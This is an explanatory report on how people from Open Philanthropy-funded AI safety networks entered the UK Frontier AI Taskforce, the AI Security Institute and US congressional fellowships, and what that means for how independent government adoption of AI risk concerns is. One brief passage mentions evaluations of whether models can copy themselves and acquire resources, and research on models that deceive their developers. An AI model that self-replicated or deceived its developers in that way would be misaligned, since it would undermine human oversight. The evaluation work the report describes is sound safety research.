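# How people from philanthropically funded AI safety networks entered government, and what that means for reading government adoption as independent

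## The funder, its network and the legal routes into government

From 2021, people with ties to Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, took posts in the British and US governments and in Congress, many to work on artificial intelligence. Over the same years, both governments adopted a concern that Open Philanthropy and its grantees had long promoted, that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and both founded institutes to test AI models. Supporters of AI safety research cite those institutes as outside confirmation that the field is serious. Critics answer that the confirmation came from the field itself, because its people staffed the institutes and advised the politicians who set them up. How far each side is right depends on details that both sides usually leave out, such as who chose a particular official, who paid the salary and what the official already believed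 on arrival.

### Open Philanthropy and its grantees

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, as it was moving from one main donor to several. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014.

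Open Philanthropy's priorities owe much to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces EA to the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Some of its members later adopted "longtermism", which Roytburg describes as putting the prevention of catastrophes that could end humanity, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or an out-of-control AI, ahead of causes with more immediate benefits. Open Philanthropy also funds global health and farm animal welfare, but it has treated advanced AI as one of a handful of possible causes of global catastrophe and has spent heavily on people who study it.

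Three of Open Philanthropy's grantees in Washington matter most for the question of personnel. Politico reported the sums in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, received $55 million before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021, which made Open Philanthropy almost its only funder. The RAND Corporation, a far older research organisation with many other clients, received $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risk and $10 million the next month for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who had been CSET's founding director, could spend both grants at his discretion. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new nonprofit that places technology specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, received nearly $3 million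 in 2022, which paid for its first fellows. CSET and RAND both told Politico that funders had no say in their conclusions.

A looser set of groups with no formal membership surrounds these. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI and estimates that a small circle of EA donors put more than $1 billion into such work, with Open Philanthropy giving by far the most. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, cited this research as evidence of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that had manufactured public distrust of AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, replied in Roytburg's article that the groups are more fragmented than Sacks suggests, and that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the topics the donors fund. Weiss-Blatt's map is good evidence that the money is concentrated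 but much weaker evidence that the groups coordinate, since many groups can share a funder and a vocabulary without taking instructions from anyone.

### Links to OpenAI and Anthropic

The charge that Open Philanthropy had a conflict of interest rests on its links to OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2016 Sam Altman of OpenAI led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. In 2021 Moskovitz put his own money into Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. By October 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance, held one of Anthropic's four board seats. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been the roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

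Critics connected these links to calls for AI licensing. Several experts at organisations that had received Open Philanthropy money had argued that companies should need a licence to build advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that only a few companies could meet this requirement, so it would entrench the existing leaders, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

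Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, called it "misguided" to think that the organisation, its funders or its grantees acted for financial gain. He said the 2017 grant supported safety work and bought no equity, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He also said that rules aimed at the most powerful models would put costs on rich companies and spare smaller ones, and that many of the organisation's AI policy grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe. Moskovitz pledged to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

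A sincere fear of advanced AI explains the grants better than a wish to enrich Anthropic does. Altman urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was also small beside a fortune that Politico estimated at nearly $19 billion. He did hold the shares personally when the disputed placements under President Biden took place, and the charity to which he later transferred them still has more to give away if Anthropic prospers. Even if the funder's motives were sincere, that doesn't make a government's agreement with the funder more independent.

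### Five routes into office

People from this network can enter government by several routes, and some give an outside body much more influence than others. The rules below are American.

In ordinary hiring, the agency selects the candidate, usually through a competitive process, pays them on the government's scale and supervises their work. No outside organisation has a formal role. Some employees, mostly senior ones, must file a public financial report, others must file a confidential one, and many don't have to file either.

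The president or an agency head chooses political appointees, and the Senate must confirm nominees for the highest posts. The government pays appointees, and they answer to political superiors who can usually dismiss them at will. Senior appointees file public financial reports. Personal recommendations count for more on this route than in competitive hiring, and no form records who made them.

Advisory board members normally keep their outside jobs and salaries. The agency they advise chooses them and may pay them little or nothing. They don't manage staff, and nobody supervises their daily work. Many serve as "special government employees", temporary officials who face somewhat looser ethics restrictions than regular staff and often disclose their finances only in confidence.

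The fourth route is an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), in effect a loan of staff to a federal agency. Congress passed the Act mainly to strengthen state and local governments, but agencies soon used it to bring experts to Washington. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that assignees filled nearly one in eight full-time-equivalent positions at the National Science Foundation in 2022. The head of the agency arranges the loan through a written agreement with the employee and the home employer, and need not advertise the post. The loan can last up to two years and be extended for up to two more.

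A nonprofit can take part only if one of its principal functions is providing advisory, research, educational or similar services to governments or to universities concerned with public management. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), the agency that wants the person certifies that the nonprofit qualifies. The person must also have worked for the nonprofit in a career position for at least 90 days before being lent to the government.

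Press accounts often get pay wrong. The U.S. Code's *Assignments to and from States* (1994) provides for two forms of assignment. An assignee who takes an appointment draws a federal salary. One who comes on "detail", by far the more common form, stays on the home employer's payroll, and the agency may reimburse all, some or none of that salary. So even when a think tank paid an official, the government may have borne some or all of the cost. In one White House case, Georgetown University paid the salary and the government reimbursed it every month, according to documents the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

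The written agreement can also specify who supervises a detailed assignee. In practice the host agency directs the work, although agencies disagree about whether an assignee may manage federal employees. Either the agency or the home employer can end the assignment at any time, which in principle gives the home employer some leverage. Cui and colleagues accept that an assignee with a job to return to may be less accountable to the president than a permanent official.

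Assignees are subject to the main federal conflict-of-interest laws. One of these, section 208 of the criminal code, forbids them to take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" in which they or their home employer have a financial interest. The term covers decisions about specific people or companies, or narrow classes of them, but not broad policy that affects a large and diverse group. An assignee from a think tank could therefore be barred from a contract decision that affects the think tank but still be free to help write general AI policy. On the wording that Cui and colleagues set out, section 208 also doesn't cover the financial interests of the employer's donors, such as a stake in an AI company.

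Public disclosure is limited. The agency keeps the agreement and reports to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel office, only when OPM asks. Some positions require an assignee to publish a financial report, but the Office of Government Ethics has advised that an assignee on detail with ad hoc duties tied to one project need not.

### Who governs fellows in Congress

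The last route is the funded fellowship, in which an outside organisation pays someone's salary for a temporary post in a public office. A federal agency can host such a fellow through an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). Politico's investigation stated that the Act also lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill, but the text of the law does not support this.

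The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* defines the "Federal agency" that may receive an assignee under the IPA. The definition covers executive agencies, military departments, the federal courts and a list of named bodies, several of them in the legislative branch, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden. It does not list the House, the Senate, their committees or members' offices. OPM may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office is hardly similar to the Congressional Budget Office, and the two chambers do not base their fellowship programmes on the IPA. The House ethics committee traces its permission to a 1977 advisory opinion, and the Senate's guidance on fellows omits the IPA from its list of underlying statutes and rules. The chambers' own rules therefore govern congressional fellows,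 while the IPA governs assignees in the executive branch and could cover one at the Library of Congress.

Those rules start from a ban on outside funding for the House's official business. In 1977 a House commission concluded that a "wall" should separate official from unofficial funds. The ban also covers free labour, as the ethics committee explained in a 1990 letter now included in the House Ethics Manual's *Guidance on Intern, Volunteer, and Fellow Programs* (2022). Fellowships are exempt if they mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests.

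The member of Congress selects or approves the fellow, whom the sponsor pays. Under the House Ethics Manual's *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees* (2022), the office should not assign duties that would benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, beyond broadening the fellow's knowledge. For example, a scientist on a drug company's payroll may work for the House Science Committee but not on legislation that would directly benefit the company. Paid fellows are subject to the same standards as House employees, but according to the manual, House rules technically "cannot be enforced against individuals who are not House employees".

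The Senate's restriction is broader. *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics, forbids a fellow with an outside funder to work on issues related to that funder's interests. The supervising senator decides whether the programme is mainly educational. Taken literally, the rule would stop a fellow whose sponsor has an AI policy programme from working on AI policy, which is the work most offices would want that fellow to do. The committee plainly expects charitable sponsors, since its example of a sponsor is a foundation (Senate Select Committee on Ethics, 2021), but the guidance does not explain whether a foundation's policy views count as an "interest" in the way that a company's profits do. A foundation that wants stricter AI law passes the House test, which depends on whether the sponsor benefits, more easily than the Senate one.

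Disclosure rules also differ between the chambers. A senator must report who pays a fellow and how much, on a public form, when the fellowship starts, every quarter and when it ends. The House has no such requirement. For *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that also places fellows in Congress, examined 442 Senate reports from 2016 to 2018. About 14 per cent omitted the source of the pay, and about the same share omitted the amount. POGO also found that an intermediary need not reveal its own donors. The forms correctly named one institute as its fellows' sponsor, though its money came partly from Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute. Similarly, a correct form for a Horizon fellow could name Horizon and omit Open Philanthropy.

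### Five kinds of tie

Even full disclosure of pay would reveal only one kind of tie between an official and the network. Press accounts tend to describe officials with any kind of tie as "linked", which hides how much the ties differ as evidence.

Pay is the easiest to document and the only one that gives an outside body a hold over someone while they are in office. It also acts as a subsidy, because an office may take a specialist for free whom it would not have hired from its own budget. A funder can therefore increase the number of people working on its subject without changing anyone's mind.

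A funder has no such hold over people once their training ends. In March 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded $593,540 in scholarships to people who wanted careers in AI policy (*Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers*, 2020). If one of those scholars later joins a government department, the scholarship is evidence of how the pool of candidates formed and what its members had studied, but it is poor evidence that anyone is directing the scholar now.

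An official's past employment gives some basis for guessing how they think, where their professional loyalties lie and where they may hope to work next. The guess is firmer for an IPA assignee, who has not left the old employer. Personal relationships mostly affect access, meaning whose calls an official returns and who is suggested for a vacant post. Marriage can also create a financial interest, because spouses usually share money. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and once lived with her brother, but of these two ties only the marriage raises a financial question.

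Shared belief leaves the least trace in official records, and disclosure forms do not cover it. It is not a sign of corruption. The Washington Examiner, in an otherwise critical article, observed that donors often support people who already agree with them, in which case the money did not buy the opinion. But shared belief matters more than the other ties when someone cites a government's decision as support for the field. An official who was already convinced before taking office that AI is dangerous, and who then helps found an institute to study the danger, may be acting honestly and may be right. Still, the decision adds little evidence beyond the official's earlier convictions, unless colleagues who did not share them examined the case and agreed.

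## The UK Frontier AI Taskforce

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government committed an initial £100 million to a new unit to work on "foundation models", the general-purpose AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and the founder of the start-up Songkick, as chair. Hogarth reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), compared the unit to the Vaccine Taskforce and promised it the same freedom to make decisions quickly. Leading AI companies had agreed to give the unit early or priority access to their models, though no law obliged them to.

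In June ministers talked about opportunity as much as danger. By 7 September, when the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report, Hogarth was describing its mission as building a research team to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". The money came in April and Sunak announced an international AI Safety Summit in June, before the advisory board and most of the researchers arrived. Their appointments therefore can't explain why the government acted, though they may explain how the unit came to understand its job. Nitarshan Rajkumar is a possible exception. He paused a PhD to join the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in April, at the invitation of the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and Hogarth said he had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts to invest in AI safety.

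### Who joined, and with what ties

Hogarth's September report and the Frontier AI Taskforce's (2023) report of 30 October name 14 people as chair, director, board members or researchers. The table lists each person's ties to the network of Open Philanthropy grantees and effective altruists.

| Person | Role in 2023 | Tie to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Belief; also held shares in Anthropic |
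| Ollie Ilott | Director | None documented; came from Sunak's private office |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board | None documented; co-founder of an investment firm |
| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | Belief; Open Philanthropy grant to his institute |
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Past work for Open Philanthropy, personal relationship, belief |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Advisory board | None documented; director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
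| Matt Collins | Advisory board | None documented; deputy national security adviser |
| Alex van Someren | Advisory board | None documented; chief scientific adviser for national security |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Advisory board | None documented; family doctor and medical leader |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | DSIT's first frontier AI researcher | None documented |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | None documented; Oxford academic |
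| David Krueger | Consultant on the research programme | Pay, as research grants; belief |
| Jade Leung | Researcher | Past employment |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Adviser on social harms | None documented |

Nine of the 14 people have no documented tie to the AI safety networks. Christiano, Krueger and Leung have ties through money, work or friendship. Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of advanced AI, but she had earlier worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, an Open Philanthropy grantee. Hogarth is connected mainly by his beliefs. In April 2023, two months before his appointment, he warned in the Financial Times against a race to build "God-like AI".

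Bengio is harder to classify. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work unrelated to effective altruism, and he became a prominent voice on catastrophic risk only in 2023. But Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, had received $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy. Google had given it about $10 million since 2016, so it would be odd to explain his opinions by the smaller grant. Chowdhury had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team and ran a nonprofit that tests AI systems for social harms, work that is often at odds with the network's priorities.

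The network was better represented among the junior staff and the outside partners. Hogarth wrote in September that some of his researchers had experience at Microsoft and DeepMind, and others at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research, three research groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. He did not give the number from each, so nobody can calculate the network's share of the research team from his reports.

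By the end of October the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, at least five of which had received Open Philanthropy money: ARC Evals, Redwood Research, RAND, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research. ARC Evals had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. Apollo looked for models that deceive their developers.

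The remaining six were Trail of Bits, Faculty, Advai, Gryphon Scientific, the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenMined. Most of them had other specialities. Trail of Bits is a cybersecurity firm, and Gryphon consulted on the life sciences. Faculty had worked for the British government for nearly a decade, including on a COVID-19 early warning system and the detection of Islamic State propaganda. CFOtech UK reported that Faculty's task for the Taskforce was to measure how far a language model could help an unskilled criminal. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment to design tests of AI's social effects. So the Taskforce depended on the network most heavily for work on the loss of human control over AI, and much less for work on cybersecurity or social harms.

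### The Citizens and Byline Times investigation

In October 2023, shortly before the summit, The Citizens, a journalism nonprofit, published a briefing on the Taskforce's members. An accompanying article in Byline Times, *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, concluded that an "elite group" at the core of British AI policy risked undue influence from private interests. Both profiled Clifford, Bengio, Krueger and Christiano.

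The investigators itemised about $2.3 million in grants to Krueger, of which Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $880,000, the Long-Term Future Fund $200,000 and the EA Foundation Fund $10,000. They found that Krueger had also helped Mila obtain its Open Philanthropy grant and had mentored people for 80,000 Hours, a careers service closely tied to effective altruism. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, Christiano worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a home with its executive director. Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, had raised £130 million in 2022 from investors including two co-founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

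The case against Clifford and Bengio therefore concerned money from Google and from people at DeepMind, which Google owns, and had little to do with effective altruism. The Citizens linked the two complaints with a theory that large technology companies benefit when governments worry about a distant apocalypse, because this draws attention away from the harm those companies do now. The theory may be right about some companies, but the investigators offered no evidence that any member of the Taskforce had acted on it.

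The Citizens phrased many of the briefing's larger claims as questions. After listing Christiano's connections, it asked how they had helped him join the Taskforce, and after describing Bengio's work with a software company, it asked whether that had played "any role". It answered neither question. It also asked why public money was going to private enterprise, but did not identify any payment by the Taskforce to a company in which a member had an interest.

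Several claims fit badly with the government's own reports. The Citizens described Krueger as "core to the taskforce", but Hogarth had written only that Krueger would work with the unit as it scoped its research before the summit. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* and BusinessCloud called the role consultative. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" the $2.3 million, but research grants to a university scientist normally pay for students, staff and computing, and neither publication showed that he had taken the money as income. The profiles left out the four board members from the security services and medicine, which made the board look more uniform than it was.

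The charge that the Taskforce ignored present harms was also too strong. The Taskforce planned demonstrations for the summit in four areas: misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Chowdhury's appointment and the partnership with the Collective Intelligence Project concerned AI's effects on society. The Citizens had a better case about the Taskforce's emphasis, since a body named after "frontier" AI was bound to spend most of its effort on the newest and most powerful models.

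The Byline Times investigation was strongest on conflicts of interest below the level of the chair. The government had published a statement about Hogarth's duty to deal with his conflicts. Byline Times asked DSIT whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and what the department's conflicts policy meant in practice for everyone else. DSIT could easily have settled the question about Christiano, but it did not respond to either question or to a general request for comment. Its silence doesn't show that he had such an interest.

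### Why the government hired this way

Hogarth's defence was that the state had almost no expertise of its own. When he arrived in June, DSIT's only frontier AI researcher had three years of experience in the field. He measured progress by the team's combined years of experience, reporting 50 after 11 weeks and 150 by the end of October. The September report came out eight weeks before the summit, where the team would have to present research to foreign governments. A normal civil service hiring competition could easily have taken most of that time.

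This is a reasonable explanation of why the Taskforce hired quickly, but less so of whom it hired. Hundreds of people applied for the technical posts, according to BusinessCloud, yet Hogarth called persuading leading researchers to join "the hardest challenge we have faced". Salaries in industry had risen far beyond what the government would pay. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote. A machine learning expert who thought the danger exaggerated had little reason to take a large pay cut to study it, so the Taskforce was likely to end up with people who already believed in its mission, even if nobody screened candidates for their opinions.

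Personal contacts also helped the Taskforce recruit. In the October report, Hogarth thanked AI researchers who, without his knowledge, had been "telling their network to join". He was referring to an "international network of people who take this technology seriously", which overlaps with Open Philanthropy's grantees but is wider. His remark is the best public evidence of informal recruitment into the Taskforce. He described researchers encouraging people they knew to apply rather than a funder choosing officials.

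How scarce expertise was depends on the question the government wanted to answer. In 2023, many academics and campaigners could have advised on biased algorithms, but far fewer people had tested whether a model could copy itself, and philanthropists worried about AI had paid for much of that work. Once ministers decided to investigate the loss of control over AI, they could find few experts outside the network. This makes the hiring easier to defend, but it also makes the advice less independent, because the field had helped to frame the question as well as train the people who answered it.

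The unusual hiring continued after the urgency of the summit had passed. British law normally requires the civil service to recruit on merit through fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, exempt appointments when the needs of the service justify it. In 2024 the institute that had grown out of the Taskforce asked for such exemptions. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the institute did so because top AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying. The Commission devised "class approvals", which let the institute fill certain kinds of post without seeking permission for each appointment. Candidates must still pass several technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute must report its appointments.

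The Civil Service Commission also publishes the names of senior appointees, and its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people at the institute, all on 24-month terms. They include Benjamin Hilton, the head of alignment, who had written about AI risk for 80,000 Hours, and Shahar Avin, who came from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Others took jobs such as software engineer or information security chief, in which their views on catastrophe hardly matter. The list gives names and job titles but no previous employers or funders, so a reader has to look for ties person by person. The interviews test whether a candidate is competent, but the scheme has no check on whether a team has enough people who might disagree with one another.

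The British arrangement is cleaner than the American fellowships in one respect, because the state pays the AI Security Institute's civil servants. In June 2026 the institute advertised for a director at £100,000 to £162,500 (*Director AISI*) and a head of research at £230,000 to £240,000 (*Chief Research Officer*). The state may not pay people on loan from other employers, such as the two secondees of 2023, whose terms Hogarth's reports left out.

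### How the Taskforce handled conflicts of interest

Hogarth had the most obvious conflict, because he owned shares in companies that the Taskforce would study. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, which DSIT last updated in February 2025, sets out what he agreed with the department's most senior official when he took the job. Four of his investments fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three at their June 2023 value, so that he gained nothing from later increases, and arranged to make no personal profit from Stability AI. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share confidential information with his outside businesses.

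Hogarth also sold his stake in Faculty, although DSIT considered the company outside the Taskforce's scope. This proved prudent when Faculty became one of the Taskforce's partners in October. He remained a partner at the venture capital firm Plural but agreed not to take part in its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. These terms are strict for a part-time public appointment, particularly the fixed sale price, which meant he would not gain financially from steering policy towards Anthropic.

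For everyone else, Hogarth's September report contained a single sentence promising that all appointments would follow DSIT's normal conflicts policy and the standard rules on jobs after government. Christiano's position called for more detail, because he sat on the advisory board while the Alignment Research Center, which he had co-founded and which then housed ARC Evals, was a partner. Neither progress report mentions whether he withdrew from discussions about the center.

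Such rules would have missed most of the network's ties anyway. Hogarth could sell his shares, but divestment could not remove ties such as Krueger's past research grant or Leung's earlier job.

### From Taskforce to AI Security Institute

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and grew quickly. In February 2024, Geoffrey Irving, a former leader of safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, joined as research directors (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). The institute then had 23 technical researchers. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, it had more than 30 by May, when Leung became chief technology officer. By June 2026 the institute had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, and a budget of £66 million a year.

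Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave it a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. The government announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, linked the change to the government's wish to move closer to President Trump's administration, and noted that on the same day Britain agreed to explore using Anthropic's models in public services. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, warned that a whole range of harms to people and society would go unaddressed.

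Meyer also thought that the institute no longer seemed to be studying whether AI might escape human control. It has since done a great deal of work on this. In 2026 the AI Security Institute listed alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, and its Alignment Project has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, argued that the institute now attends only to security risks, meaning threats from malicious outsiders. That also overstates the change, because its research areas still include AI's influence on people and the resilience of society. But she was right that the institute had dropped the language of unequal outcomes and public accountability.

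Labour's changes removed the topic that the network's critics cared about most and kept the network's main concern. If Kyle had regarded loss of control as an eccentric interest of Sunak's advisers, he could easily have dropped it when the institute was renamed. The decision to keep it is some evidence that people beyond its first promoters had come to share the concern, but the evidence would be stronger if Labour had taken its advice from elsewhere. By June 2026 the prime minister's adviser on AI was Leung, who had helped build the institute and was also its chief technology officer.

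The institute continued after Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT, its parent department. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, described it as the anchor of Britain's influence on AI governance and the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Luke Cavanaugh was a summer fellow at GovAI at the time, so this praise came partly from inside the network. The early access is a more useful sign of the institute's standing, though Anthropic has its own links to the network.

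That access is also fragile. Politico reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies finished their own reviews. The companies restored access after 17 days. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute still has no legal power to demand a model and relies on the companies' goodwill, much as the Taskforce did in 2023.

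People with ties to the network still hold senior positions, but the executive leadership has moved towards career officials and political advisers. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, was interim director until August 2026. His successor is Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and longtime government adviser who helped to establish the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Nate Burnikell, who had spent a decade in various government departments, became chief strategy officer. By 30 November, de Zoete and Burnikell were writing as the institute's directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). No documented pay or past employment links either of them to the network.

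Leung gave up both her full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would also be security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a newer, separate body in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott, the first director of the Frontier AI Taskforce, now runs the new body as a senior civil servant. In mid-2026, Hogarth was still the institute's chair, Irving its chief scientist and Bengio a member of its advisory board.

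### Sunak's job at Anthropic

People have also moved from government to AI companies. In 2025 Sunak, by then a backbench MP, became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. Former ministers had to seek advice on such jobs from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which published its findings in *Business Appointment Application* (2025).

The committee found no sign that Sunak had made any decision in office in expectation of a job. He had met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a round table with other company leaders in May 2023 but had held no one-to-one meeting with the company. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made about Anthropic specifically. But he had been the driving force behind the summit and had announced the institute, and the committee accepted that his policies "could be seen as beneficial to a company such as Anthropic". It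 also thought it reasonable to worry that the job might appear to give the company unfair access to government.

ACOBA therefore set conditions that barred Sunak, for two years after leaving office, from lobbying the British government for Anthropic, starting any contact with it on the company's behalf or advising on bids for government contracts. The committee limited his work to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and permanently barred him from using privileged information from his time as a minister. Sunak told the committee that he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he had founded with his wife.

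The donation removes most of his personal profit, and an offer made after he had lost power is poor evidence about his motives in 2023. But ministers and officials can see that a politician who championed AI safety later took a role at a leading AI company. The two-year conditions ran from his last day in office in July 2024 and expired in July 2026, the month Burnham became prime minister.

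## Horizon fellows in Congress

The British government put its new AI experts on the public payroll, but US senators can take on AI specialists whose salaries someone else pays. Horizon supplies many of these specialists, and by autumn 2023 its fellows were working for several of the senators most active on AI.

### How the fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits people who know AI, biotechnology or another emerging technology well. In its notice for the 2026 cohort, it asked for evidence of expertise, such as research, work experience or "deep self-study", but did not ask for policy experience. Applicants choose a track in the executive branch, Congress or think tanks, and the think tank track has a junior version for recent graduates.

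Fellows receive about ten weeks of part-time, remote training in how policy is made, along with mentoring. The Horizon Institute for Public Service then helps them find a host. Its executive director and co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, has said that it does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices, and the office must agree to take the fellow. The fellow then works full time under the office's staff. In a notice for the 2027 cohort, Horizon offered one to two years of funding.

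Horizon fellows are well paid. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026) lists base salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $17,000 towards benefits. The senior salary exceeds the $175,000 that Horizon paid Zwetsloot in 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile drawn from tax filings.

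Offices take fellows because they have few specialists of their own. Irwin (2026) reported in the AI publication Transformer that, as late as October 2026, no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. A typical office assigns AI to an aide who also covers several other subjects, and committee staff supply most of the technical knowledge. Zwetsloot has said he would prefer Congress to have permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it, and that he hopes fellowships like Horizon's will one day be unnecessary. The shortage of specialists also makes fellows influential, since a generalist aide may be unable to check their advice.

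### From Open Philanthropy's programme to a separate body

The first cohort was part of Open Philanthropy's own programme, the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy committed $2,869,940 to it, or about $191,000 for each of 15 fellows, including the cost of running the programme. Only two fellows went to Congress, one to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and the other to a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. Three joined federal agencies, including the Department of Defense. The other ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, among them the Brookings Institution, CSET and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

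Open Philanthropy made these grants to individual fellows and to some of their hosts, though press accounts often call the money Horizon's seed funding. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that Horizon's founders ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they had a legal entity that could pay salaries. He said that even then, Open Philanthropy played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows.

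Horizon's first tax return partly supports him. The return for 2022, reproduced in Siviq's database entry *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, lists screening and reviewing applications as Horizon's main activity. Horizon had two employees and spent only $222,005 that year. But Open Philanthropy had invited the applications for the first cohort under its own name and published a description of the candidates it wanted. It helped decide who would apply, then left the choice of individuals to Horizon.

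Horizon also drew its leaders from the network. Zwetsloot and the senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, and CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Horizon's three voting board members in 2022 were Zwetsloot, managing director Joan Gass, and Helen Toner, a CSET researcher who was then also on OpenAI's board. Horizon's tax return for that year counted one of the three as independent. By 2024 Toner was no longer on the list of officers and directors, which now included four unpaid, part-time members.

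### What Politico documented

On 13 October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation by Brendan Bordelon. He reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows across Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had picked three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who had just joined the Republican Josh Hawley in proposing a licensing system for advanced AI. The table gives Politico's findings on each congressional office and the office's response.

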